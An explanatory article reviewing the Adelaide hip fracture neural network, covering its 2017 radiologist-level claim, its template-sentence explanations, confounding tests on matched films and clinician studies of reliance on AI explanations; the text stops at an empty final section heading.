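# The Adelaide hip fracture model and its text explanations: what was claimed and how it held up

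## How the hip fracture model was built and tested in 2017

The Adelaide hip fracture model is a neural network, a program that learns a task from labelled examples. It gives an x-ray of one hip a score, and a higher score means a fracture is more likely. William Gale, a computer scientist at the University of Adelaide, built it with the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and the researchers Gustavo Carneiro, Andrew Bradley and Lyle Palmer, using ten years of x-rays from a single Australian hospital. They reported performance "equivalent to a human radiologist" in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017), a preprint released before peer review. The group then trained a second network to describe the fractures in short sentences. Over the next five years, Oakden-Rayner and various co-authors re-examined the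 first model several times and found weaknesses that the 2017 test had not exposed.

### Hip fractures and the frontal x-ray

A hip fracture is a break near the top of the femur, the thigh bone. About 20,000 older Australians have one each year, according to *Hip-hip-hooray*, a 2025 article from the medical research institute NeuRA. *Hip fracture incidence and post-fracture mortality in Victoria, Australia* (2023) followed 31,578 people aged 50 or over after a first hip fracture; 8% died within 30 days and 25% within a year. Gale and colleagues note that fewer than half of patients regain the ability to live independently.

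Doctors usually diagnose a hip fracture from an x-ray of the pelvis taken from the front, which may be the only film they have in an emergency department. The film shows a three-dimensional bone in two dimensions, and if the two sides of a crack have not moved apart, the bone's outline may show no step. *The Necessity of CT Hip Scans* (2021) describes small undisplaced fractures turning up later in patients whose first films looked normal. Radiologists call such fractures occult. In *Investigation of Occult Hip Fractures*, Gill, Smith and colleagues (2013) report that first x-rays may miss up to 10% of hip fractures. They also followed 92 patients who had a clear x-ray but were still suspected of having a fracture, and CT or MRI scans found fractures in 34 of them. *Occult fractures of the proximal femur* (2015) gives a lower rate of between 4% and 5%, based on seven years of records from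 one trauma centre. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) call hip fracture the most commonly missed diagnosis on pelvic x-rays, and link delay to higher costs and worse outcomes.

The location of the break also matters. The femur ends in a ball, the femoral head, which sits in the socket of the pelvis. A short neck joins the head to the shaft, and two bony knobs, the greater and lesser trochanters, mark where the neck and shaft meet. *One-year mortality risk in older individuals with femoral intertrochanteric fracture* (2024) divides hip fractures into two main types: intracapsular fractures of the neck, which lie inside the capsule around the joint, and extracapsular fractures around the trochanters, which lie outside it. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment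 medical AI study design* (2021), uses finer labels. Among 643 fractures from the Adelaide hospital, 169 were subcapital (just under the head), 81 cervical (further along the neck), 319 pertrochanteric (through the trochanters) and 29 subtrochanteric (below them).

### How to score a fracture test

A fracture test can miss a real fracture or report one in an unfractured hip. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real fractures that the test finds. Specificity is the share of unfractured hips that it reports as unfractured. Precision is the share of reported fractures that are real.

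Precision has a complication, in that it depends on how common fractures are among the hips under test. If $p$ is the share of hips with a fracture, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, precision is about 99% when half the hips are fractured and about 91% when one in ten is. Precision falls because more of the hips are sound, so the same test gives more false positives.

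The model outputs a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off, or operating point, above which a score counts as a fracture. Lowering the cut-off catches more fractures but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the curve in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fracture. A value of 1 is perfect, and the University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2026) equates a value near 0.5 with guessing.

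Radiologists are hard to score by AUC. In *Docs are ROCs*, a 2020 article on comparing doctors with software, Oakden-Rayner points out that a doctor who answers yes or no produces a single point on the plot, while a model produces a curve. Researchers can build a curve for doctors by asking them to rate their confidence, but Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, found problems with this method in a study of bowel scans. The readers' ratings clustered at two values, and most of the area under the resulting curves came from regions with no patient data. The 2017 preprint therefore reports an AUC for the model and only a point for the humans.

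### The films and their labels

Gale and colleagues took all the pelvic x-rays from 2005 to 2015 in the archive of the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a large public teaching hospital. They cut each film into two images, one for each hip, which gave 53,278 images. In their abstract, they describe the training data as about 53,000 "studies", a word that normally means patient examinations. The figure counts single hips, including those held back for testing, so the number of examinations was a good deal smaller. In her thesis, which divides the archive slightly differently, Oakden-Rayner lists 45,786 hip images for development, from 32,182 films of 18,178 patients.

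Each image needed a label, fracture or no fracture. Hip fractures are easier to label than most x-ray findings because the joint bears weight, so even a small crack soon causes severe pain. Nearly every patient with a fracture should therefore appear in the x-ray reports, the surgical records or the mortality records, and the team expected labels from these sources to be more than 99% accurate.

The team first labelled the images more crudely, by combining the orthopaedic surgeons' records with a keyword search of the radiology reports and treating every hip without a match as unfractured. About 95% of these labels were right. At that rate, about 168 of the 3,354 images in the eventual test set would have been labelled wrongly, and the set had only 348 real fractures. Most of the errors were fractures that the records search had missed.

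To find the labelling errors without rereading the whole archive, the team trained a network on the imperfect labels and looked at where its output disagreed with them. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the images that were labelled as having no fracture but that the network scored as fractures, and corrected the wrong labels, and the team repeated this process several times. She then made one pass through the images that were labelled as fractures but that the network scored as negative. In all she reviewed 3,371 images, or 7.4% of the training set, and label accuracy rose to over 99.9%. Oakden-Rayner writes in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*, a blog post about the later sentence generator, that the dataset still took six months to produce.

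The method cannot catch a fracture that both the records and the network missed, because only disagreements between them were reviewed. A few such errors do little harm in training, but in a test they would inflate the model's results, because the missed fractures would be scored as correct answers. Oakden-Rayner therefore checked the entire test set by hand, using all the available records.

### From film to score

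A hospital archive holds the films that a fracture detector needs, but also side views, chest films and films of hips with surgical screws. Gale and colleagues trained three small convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns, to separate the usable films from the rest.

- The first picked out frontal pelvic films. It learned from 581 cases, and its precision and recall were both above 99% on 300 others.
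- The second located the neck of the femur, so that the software could cut out a square of 1024 x 1024 pixels around it. The team trained it on 300 cases and judged 97% of its crops adequate, meaning that they took in the femoral head and both trochanters.
- The third removed hips with metal implants. It learned from 5,330 cases that the team had found by keyword search in the reports, and it caught all the metal in a check on 300 cases.

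Each network took a radiologist less than an hour of labelling. The third network also limits which hips the final results cover. The Adelaide model was never meant to handle hips that had already been pinned or replaced, though these can break again.

The original films measured more than 3000 x 3000 pixels, too many for the main network to process easily. Cropping cut the pixel count to roughly a ninth and kept full resolution in the one region where a relevant fracture can occur. The usual remedy, shrinking the whole image, risks blurring out a hairline fracture.

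The main network was a DenseNet. In an ordinary network, each layer works on the output of the layer before it. A DenseNet adds direct connections from earlier layers to later ones, which researchers think helps preserve useful detail. This one had 172 layers but only 1.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The team also tried a ten-layer network with 4.7 million parameters, and some networks that other researchers had already trained on other images, which required shrinking the films. The DenseNet's AUC was 0.035 higher than either alternative on the validation set, the images reserved for choosing between designs. The alternatives differed from it in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from resolution and how much from depth.

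The team trained the network on two targets. The main one was whether there was a fracture. The second was whether the fracture was intracapsular, extracapsular or absent, which pushed the network to learn where the break was. Oakden-Rayner later wrote that this second target improved detection "quite a bit", though the preprint doesn't include a figure. The team also trained on slightly shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the images, and adjusted pixel brightness to even out differences between films. Each of these steps added about 0.01 to the AUC. The final training run took around 22 hours on one workstation.

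### The test

The team split the images at random into 45,492 for training, 4,432 for validation and 3,354 for the test, and kept each patient's images within one set. The test images all came from the emergency department, which made the test demanding because doctors there often have no side view or scan and must begin treatment before a radiologist's formal report arrives. About 19% of the test patients had a fracture, but only 10% of the hips (348 of 3,354) did, because a patient with one broken hip usually contributed an image of the unbroken one as well.

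The model reached an AUC of 0.994 on this test set. The set allows about 1,046,000 pairings of a fractured hip with an unfractured one, and the model scored the fractured hip higher in all but about 6,000 of them. Gale and colleagues believed this was the highest AUC yet reported for automated diagnosis in a large-scale medical task.

The Adelaide team also compared the model with an earlier hip fracture system by Kazi and colleagues, who had worked with only 669 X-rays. To match the earlier test, they used a balanced subset of 348 fractured and 348 unfractured hips. The Adelaide model was 97% accurate, against 88% for the best earlier version, which needed a human to mark the femoral neck first. The gap is wide, but it is only a rough guide because the two groups used different images.

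To measure human performance, Gale and colleagues used the reports that the hospital's radiologists had written on the same films at the time. These radiologists often had more information than the frontal film. They might have had a side view, a conversation with the treating doctor or, because reports at this hospital were often final only hours later, a follow-up scan. The reports rarely mention such help, and the team assumed there had been none unless the report made it plain. They counted a report as an error only if its diagnosis was wrong, if it said the diagnosis had required more than the frontal film, or if more imaging was clearly needed to reach a diagnosis. "There is a subtle fracture, consider CT to confirm" counted as finding the fracture, while "equivocal appearance, CT recommended" counted as a failure. Because the radiologists got credit for diagnoses they may have made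 with extra help, the team called the result an upper bound on what humans could do with the frontal film alone.

The preprint gives the results as percentages, for the radiologists and for the model at two operating points. The counts below convert those percentages into numbers of hips. They come from rounded figures, so each could be off by two or three.

| | Fractures missed (of 348) | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
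|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 10 | 25 | 97% | 93% |
| Model, high-precision point | 28 | 10 | 92% | 97% |
| Model, high-sensitivity point | 17 | 29 | 95% | 92% |

All three rows have an accuracy of 99%, which says little, because a program that called every hip unfractured would score 90%. (Gale and colleagues give the number of unfractured hips as 2,997, where subtraction yields 3,006. The difference does not affect the counts.)

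### "Radiologist-level" and "equivalent"

At the high-sensitivity point, the radiologists missed fewer fractures than the model (10 against 17) and raised fewer false alarms (25 against 29). These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the authors based their case for equivalence on this. They reported no significant difference between the model and the human estimate at either operating point.

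A non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists inferring one from the other among the common misreadings of statistical tests, because data that are compatible with zero difference are usually compatible with many other differences too. The comparison here included only 348 fractures. A rough 95% interval for the gap in sensitivity, treating the two sets of results as independent, runs from the model being one percentage point better to its being five points worse. Five points would mean 17 extra missed fractures in a group of this size. To show equivalence, the team would have had to name in advance the largest gap they considered harmless and then show that the data ruled out anything bigger, but they did not do this.

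For the high-precision point, even "no significant difference" looks doubtful. Of the same 348 fractures, the model missed about 28 and the radiologists about 10. If both were equally likely to miss a fracture, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time, or less than 5% with the rounding most favourable to the model (27 against 12). The model raised fewer false alarms, so its combined score for precision and recall equals the radiologists'. But a false alarm typically leads to a CT scan, while a missed fracture can delay an operation on a frail patient, and few emergency doctors would consider the two equally serious.

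The 2017 paper argues that its baseline favoured the radiologists, who had help, so a model that came close to them might have won on equal terms. This is reasonable, and probably right about the direction of the largest bias, but "upper bound" is a little too strong a description of the radiologists' score. A radiologist who wrote "equivocal" and asked for a CT scan was practising sensible medicine, but was marked down for it. Forced to choose, as the model was, that radiologist might well have chosen correctly. The estimate also pools many reports into one point. In her thesis, Oakden-Rayner argues that averaging sensitivity and specificity across readers tends to understate human skill, because cautious and aggressive readers lie along a curve and their average falls below it. The effect may be slight here because the error rates are so low, but it works against the radiologists.

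A more basic problem is that no radiologist read these films under the same conditions as the model. "Radiologist-level" suggests that the two were compared on the same task, but the team estimated radiologists' performance from written records. They acknowledged that it was hard to estimate this way and wrote that they were already working on a direct comparison with human experts, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published in 2022.

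The data also came from one hospital. Keeping the training and test patients separate guards against the crudest form of leakage, in which a model recognises someone from training, but the two sets of films still shared the same x-ray machines, staff and local habits, which a network can pick up on. The 2017 result shows that the model ranked hips extremely well at the Royal Adelaide, but nobody had yet reported running it on films from anywhere else.

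## Explaining the model's decisions in sentences

A doctor who doubts the Adelaide model's score can only look at the X-ray again, so in 2018 the team added a second network that describes the fracture in a sentence. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) described the method in a preprint, *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, and Oakden-Rayner argued for it more informally in "Explain yourself, machine". Gale, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) published a conference version, *Producing radiologist quality reports for interpretable deep learning*, at ISBI, a symposium on biomedical imaging.

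### The argument for sentences

In the preprint, Gale and colleagues say that machine learning specialists want an explanation of the mechanism inside the model, while doctors want what they already get from other doctors, a few words about what the film shows. They concede that a colleague's account is often post hoc, meaning that it comes after the decision and may not reflect how the colleague reached it, but doctors accept it anyway. Oakden-Rayner adds that nobody calls radiology untrustworthy, although radiologists have no idea how their own visual cortex recognises things.

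She says a good radiology report covers "what" and "where", and that each helps the reader catch mistakes. A report that describes an irregular breast mass and then reports no evidence of cancer contradicts itself, probably because a typist dropped "no" from the first sentence. A report that puts a broken hand bone in the right foot is also plainly wrong, and a reader with the films can work out what the radiologist meant. She gets a phone call about a transcription error every month or two.

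A saliency map, the usual explanation for an imaging model, is a heatmap of the regions that most affected its output. Oakden-Rayner grants that it answers about half of the question "where". It doesn't identify the feature inside the bright region, and a bright region is hard to interpret on a film with no fracture. Surgeons had similar complaints in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where saliency maps had the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques tested. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the software is looking but not how confident it is.

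The obvious alternative was to train a network on real radiology reports. Earlier attempts had produced text that was ungrammatical, repetitive and sometimes named the wrong side of the body. Oakden-Rayner blames the variety of the reports, since two doctors will word the same finding differently and so will one doctor on different days. But she thinks most diseases have fewer than five features worth mentioning. For appendicitis, they are an enlarged appendix and streaky fat around it. A few well-chosen words are enough because the reader can fill in the rest. For example, a horse-like animal with black and white stripes has to be a zebra, but black and white animals grazing on grass are probably cows.

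### From labels to sentences

The team chose to describe hip fractures by location, displacement (how far the pieces have moved apart), comminution (whether the bone has broken into several fragments) and impaction (whether one piece has been pushed into another). Oakden-Rayner labelled all 4,010 fractures in under three hours, or less than three seconds each, because describing a known fracture is much easier than finding one.

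The team turned the labels into sentences with a fixed template. For a fracture, the sentence began with "There is a", followed by the degree of displacement, "comminuted" or "impacted" where they applied, the location on the neck of the femur, and any avulsed fragment (a piece that has pulled away). Every unfractured hip got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study". The vocabulary totalled 26 words.

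They then froze the Adelaide model, so that further training could not change it, and trained a second network to produce the sentences from its internal features. Just before it computes a score, the Adelaide model represents the image as an 8 x 8 grid, with 412 numbers for each of the 64 regions. The sentence network takes in this grid and produces one word at a time. At its core are two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which carry a memory forward from one word to the next. Each word involves three operations:

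1. An attention mechanism gives every region a weight between 0 and 1, based on the grid and the network's memory so far. Regions with low weights have little influence on the next word.
2. The first LSTM layer takes in the weighted grid and updates its memory, a list of 512 numbers. The second layer does the same with the output of the first.
3. An output layer combines the second layer's memory, the weighted grid and the previous word. It gives a probability to each of 30 options, which are the 26 words and four special markers, including one that ends the sentence.

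For a mildly displaced subcapital fracture with several fragments, the target sentence is "There is a mildly displaced comminuted fracture of the subcapital neck of femur". Producing it takes 14 steps, one for each of the 13 words and one for an end marker, but the template allows more than one option at only six of them. Starting with "there" rather than "no" indicates a fracture. "Mildly" gives the displacement and "comminuted" the fragmentation, and going straight on to "fracture" rules out impaction. "Subcapital" gives the location. Stopping after "femur" means there is no avulsed fragment.

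Training adjusts the sentence network to reduce a loss, the length-normalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{y}_t^{\top}\log \tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, $\mathbf{y}_t$ is a list with a 1 for the correct word and 0 for all the others, and $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t$ is the network's list of probabilities. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word. If it gave "mildly" a probability of 0.6 and every other correct word 0.99, the loss would be about 0.05. The loss would rise to 0.17 if "mildly" got only 0.1. Dividing by $L$ stops long sentences from counting for more than short ones. The preprint omits the minus sign, which must be a misprint, since reducing the loss without it would train the network to avoid the correct words.

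In a footnote to the blog post, Oakden-Rayner concedes that the team could have used a simpler design, training an ordinary classifier to pick the labels and then filling in the template. She expected this to perform as well as the LSTM. The team preferred the LSTM because it would make adding words later easier, a justification she calls "reasonably weak". The template allows only about a hundred different sentences, so the text holds no more information than a few labels would.

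### Three tests of the sentences

The first test used BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short runs of words a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence. On the 348 fractures in the test set, the network scored 78.0 out of 100. The same design trained on the original radiology reports scored 25.7. Each network was scored against the kind of sentence it had trained on, and the template sentences are nearly all alike, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. In the example above, a sentence with the wrong displacement and the wrong location would still match 11 of the 13 words, or 85%. The network's score for single words was 91.9. Gale and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

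For the second test, Oakden-Rayner took 200 randomly chosen fractures and judged whether the text properly described the "character" of each one, meaning everything except its location.

| | Location right | Character right |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiology reports | 99% | 78% |
| Generated sentences | 90% | 98% |

The original reports scored lower mainly because they left out the fracture's character. The radiologists who wrote them didn't know that anyone would look for these terms, while the network was trained almost entirely on them. Oakden-Rayner had also made the labels, so the 98% shows how well the network learned her way of describing fractures, and another radiologist might have disagreed with some of it. Most of the location errors were off by one zone. She considers such errors unimportant, but in one of her examples the network described a fracture across the femoral neck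 as running between the trochanters. The first kind of fracture is inside the joint capsule and the second is outside it, and surgeons often treat them differently.

In the third test, five doctors with three to seven years of experience rated explanations for 30 fractures, on a scale from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). The team told them to assume that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. The saliency maps were made with SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps from many copies of an image with random noise added. The maps averaged 4.4, the sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. The doctors largely agreed, with scores of 2 to 6 for the maps, 6 to 8 for the sentences and 8 or 9 for the combination. Gale and colleagues wrote in the 2018 abstract that doctors prefer the sentences, and in the conference version they narrowed this to "the cohort of doctors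 tested".

All 30 cases were real fractures, so every explanation accompanied a correct diagnosis. The ratings measure satisfaction and don't show whether a doctor would have noticed a false alarm. The team drew the cases equally from the mild, moderate and severe displacement groups, leaving out the fourth grade in Oakden-Rayner's labels, "subtle". Subtle fractures are presumably the hardest for a doctor to check on the film.

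A false alarm would also have tested the argument for explaining decisions in sentences. Oakden-Rayner valued reports partly because a mistake can leave a contradiction in the text. The template cannot produce such a contradiction, so a sentence describing a nonexistent fracture would be as fluent and specific as any other. The doctor could still check the location against the film. The study didn't examine whether a confidently worded description would help with that check or persuade the doctor to see a crack in a sound bone.

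### What the frozen model had learned

Because the team had never retrained the Adelaide model, Oakden-Rayner also concluded that it must already have learned fine-grained location and fracture character "despite never being trained on them", and that what is in the black box is therefore "pretty sensible". This slightly overstates the case for location, since the model had already trained on whether a break was inside or outside the joint capsule, and it is a shorter step from there to the finer zones. The claim is more impressive for displacement and comminution, which the model's training labels did not cover.

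The sentence network's results suggest that displacement can be recovered from the 26,368 numbers in the grid, but a network can hold information that it doesn't use, so displacement may have had little effect on the fracture score. Any features that capture the shape of the bone in detail would probably let a second network learn to describe displacement. The team could have trained the same sentence network on features from an untrained model, to see how much of the description came from the fracture training. They could also have removed the displacement information from the grid and checked whether the fracture score changed. The preprint reports neither experiment, so I'd treat the sentence as a second description of the film, made from the same features as the score, rather than as the reason for the score.

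### The "false hope" paper

Three years later Oakden-Rayner co-wrote a paper that was much more critical of explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors cannot reliably tell from an explanation whether an AI decision about a patient is right.

The paper's main example is a heatmap from a network that detects pneumonia on chest x-rays. A doctor looking at the bright region cannot tell whether the network responded to cloudy lung, the outline of the heart, or some texture left by the x-ray equipment. People tend to assume that it used the feature they would have used. The paper cites an experiment in which even untrained networks produced reassuring heatmaps. In another, researchers altered images just enough to make a network misclassify them, and the heatmaps hardly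 changed. The methods they tested included SmoothGrad, which the hip study used.

Some of the paper's objections apply to sentences as much as to heatmaps. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, and researchers rarely measure how often this happens. The explanation also describes what the model did, while the doctor needs to know whether that was justified. And because people already over-trust computers, a plausible explanation may make them less vigilant.

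Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on testing instead. They think AI should earn trust in the same way as acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. The three still think explanations can help developers and auditors, who can look for faults across many cases. In the explainability chapter of her thesis, Oakden-Rayner adds that several studies have found clinicians less likely to recognise bad AI decisions when they had explanations. She says explanations may widen the "implementation gap" between promising laboratory results and disappointing clinical ones.

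The "false hope" paper cites the work on hip fracture sentences once, as reference 32, as its example of text-based descriptions. The entry has the ISBI paper's title and author order but a 2018 date and a link to the preprint, so it refers to the same work. The paper oddly groups this work with methods usually considered inherently explainable, in which the model trains on the task and the explanatory features together. The hip team had frozen their model and added the sentences afterwards, which is post-hoc by any ordinary definition. The paper's specific criticism of this group is mild. It says that a human still has to judge whether the model picked the right features.

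On the facts, the 2021 paper departs from the earlier position less than its title suggests, since the 2018 preprint had already acknowledged that an explanation may not reflect the decision. The goal changed more. In the blog post, Oakden-Rayner had put off the question of whether we can trust a decision without understanding what informed it, and asked whether a model could explain itself in a way that convinces people. By 2021 she and her co-authors regarded convincing people as a risk if the explanation doesn't also help them catch errors. By that standard, the score of 8.8 out of 10 is no evidence of safety. But neither the paper nor the thesis chapter explicitly withdraws the claims about the hip sentences.

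In 2018 the model was compared to a colleague whose word we accept, but in 2021 it was compared to a drug that has passed its trials. The second comparison seems better to me. Doctors accept a radiologist's report partly because of the radiologist's training and record, which a template sentence lacks.

### Later experiments with clinicians

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the missing test. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students with training in chest x-rays, most of whom were not radiologists. Each judged 80 x-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with a saliency map, a text explanation, both, or neither, with 20 x-rays in each condition.

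As in Adelaide, the participants much preferred text to heatmaps. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Over all the films, the type of explanation did not significantly affect participants' accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, their accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with both. The comparison with no explanation is less clear-cut. Kayser and colleagues highlight a significant increase of about 10% in agreement with wrong advice where the text was relatively accurate about the film. This is a concern for the hip sentences because they were promoted as accurate descriptions.

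In this experiment, text combined with heatmaps beat text alone by 7.1 points on films where a right answer came with a good explanation or a wrong answer came with a poor one. This gives some support to the Adelaide doctors' preference for having both.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, got a different ranking from 33 participants, mostly physicians and the rest medical students. Adding a heatmap to a written report lowered its rating for practical use from 3.36 to 2.88 out of 5. Participants gave the highest rating, 3.88, to a report with a box drawn around the abnormality. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the methods, and heatmaps, rather than text, led to the most wrong answers. But each method came with only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so the differences may come from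 the particular cases. I put more weight on Kayser and colleagues, who used 20 films per condition.

The kind of text also seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from the language model GPT-4, and used no heatmaps. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, about as often as those who got a brief answer. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

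GPT-4 was right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (80%) than when it gave brief answers (75%), so the headline benefit of the reasoning may partly reflect more accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning, but this also removed some of the cases where advice could have made the most difference.

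Other results are more favourable or at least neutral. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with detailed explanations in their own field's terms than with AI advice alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, found that text explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns that this doesn't mean the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

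On balance, text can increase reliance on wrong advice, but how much depends on what the text contains and what it is compared with. Few researchers have studied this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-three explicitly measured trust, and about three-quarters of those reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI output, with two positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the Adelaide test, with five doctors, would have received that rating.

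## Re-analysis of the test results for confounding and weak subtypes

The sentence generator did not show what the fracture score depends on. Two later studies looked for evidence in the Royal Adelaide test data, without new readers or films from a second hospital. Badgeley and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner and Gale, checked whether the model was detecting fractures or only the kind of patient who tends to have one. They published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2019 as *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. The second study examined which fractures the model missed. An overall AUC can't answer either question, because it measures how well the model ranks cases regardless of what the ranking is based on, and because it mostly reflects performance on the most common kinds of fracture.

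### Testing on matched films

A confounding variable is linked to fracture and can also affect the X-ray image. For example, a patient who has just fallen may be X-rayed in the emergency room, while a patient with long-standing arthritis is X-rayed on a different machine in a clinic. If 80% of fractured hips and 30% of unfractured ones were X-rayed on the emergency machine, a program that identified only the machine would have an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. Testing on a random sample from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because the machine would be linked to fracture in that sample too.

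To remove the pattern, the researchers match each film that shows a fracture with one that doesn't, from a similar patient and taken in similar circumstances. In the example, 80% of each group would then come from the emergency scanner, and the program's AUC would drop to 0.5, no better than chance. The AUC of a program that responded to the fracture itself would drop only a little.

Badgeley and colleagues first tried this on their own network, trained on 17,587 films from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They had records of five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. Their models predicted all 19 from the film better than chance. They identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and detected a priority order (0.79) about as well as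 a fracture (0.78). Fifteen of the 19 variables were significantly associated with fracture.

The team then built four smaller test sets, each with the same 207 fractured films and about as many unfractured ones. They chose the unfractured films either at random or by taking the closest available match for each fracture. The AUCs below are from the published paper and the counts from the 2018 preprint.

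| How the team chose the unfractured films | AUC | Fractures found (of 207) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 | 155 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 | 153 | 128 of 204 |

With full matching, the Mount Sinai network did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). It still flagged about three-quarters of the fractures, but it now also flagged nearly two-thirds of the unfractured hips, because those patients resembled the fracture patients. Matching on age and sex alone, as other researchers had done, would not have revealed the problem.

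This network was weak, partly by design. Badgeley and colleagues say they simplified the training because they wanted to compare many models, not build the best one. They took a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs and reduced its 2,048 features to the ten combinations that varied most from film to film. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so little information about the bone may have been left. The collapse shows that an AUC of 0.78 can come almost entirely from confounding variables, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in better-built networks.

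The team accepts that software working entirely alone may benefit from relying on such variables. But a doctor who combines the score with the patient's age and history may count the same evidence twice, because the score may already include them. The team simulated this with a formula that treats the score and the other facts as independent. Its AUC was 0.90, against 0.91 for a model that learned from everything together. The loss was statistically significant but small.

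### The Adelaide model under matching

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide model's results, and its performance held up. The AUC was 0.99 with randomly chosen unfractured films and 0.99 with fully matched ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). A non-significant result is weak evidence by itself, as in the 2017 comparison with radiologists, but here the 95% interval for the matched test ran from 0.98 to 1.0, which rules out a large fall.

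The paper offers several reasons for the contrast:

- **Cropping.** The Adelaide software cut out the hip joint before looking for a fracture. Traces of the scanner or hospital can lie at the edge of a film, outside the patient's body, and cropping removes some of them.
- **Resolution.** The Adelaide model used 1024 x 1024 pixels for the joint alone. The Mount Sinai network had 299 x 299 for the whole film, or about a twelfth as many pixels for a much larger area.
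- **Labels.** Oakden-Rayner had corrected many of the Adelaide labels by hand. At Mount Sinai, a language-processing program inferred them from radiologists' notes, and counted a fracture anywhere in the image.
- **Training cases.** The Mount Sinai network had only 572 fractured films to learn from, while the Adelaide archive supplied several thousand.
- **Patients.** The paper describes the Adelaide patients as emergency patients, whereas Mount Sinai's also included inpatients and outpatients.

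The last point is true only of the Adelaide test set. Gale and colleagues included both inpatients and outpatients in the training data, so their model could have learned to associate signs of an outpatient film with an unfractured hip. But that couldn't have raised its score on the 2017 test, because every test film came from the same department.

These explanations are plausible, but the two models differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show which differences mattered. For instance, retraining the Adelaide network on whole, shrunken films would have tested the first two together.

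The matched test was also easier to pass in Adelaide. There were fewer variables to match on and, according to the preprint, they were more weakly linked to fracture, so matching could remove less confounding. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the exact scanner models were not available in the Adelaide data. The scanner was the variable that could be predicted most accurately from the Mount Sinai films, and it was presumably missing from the Adelaide matching. A model that got some of its accuracy from differences between scanners could therefore have passed.

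Such differences are much less likely to explain most of the accuracy. At Mount Sinai, predicting fracture from the patient and process variables without the film gave an AUC of 0.87. The unrecorded variables in Adelaide would have to predict fracture almost perfectly to produce an AUC of 0.99 on their own, among patients who had all come to the same emergency department. The Adelaide model most likely does detect fractures, though unrecorded variables may have raised its accuracy slightly.

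### Testing each kind of fracture

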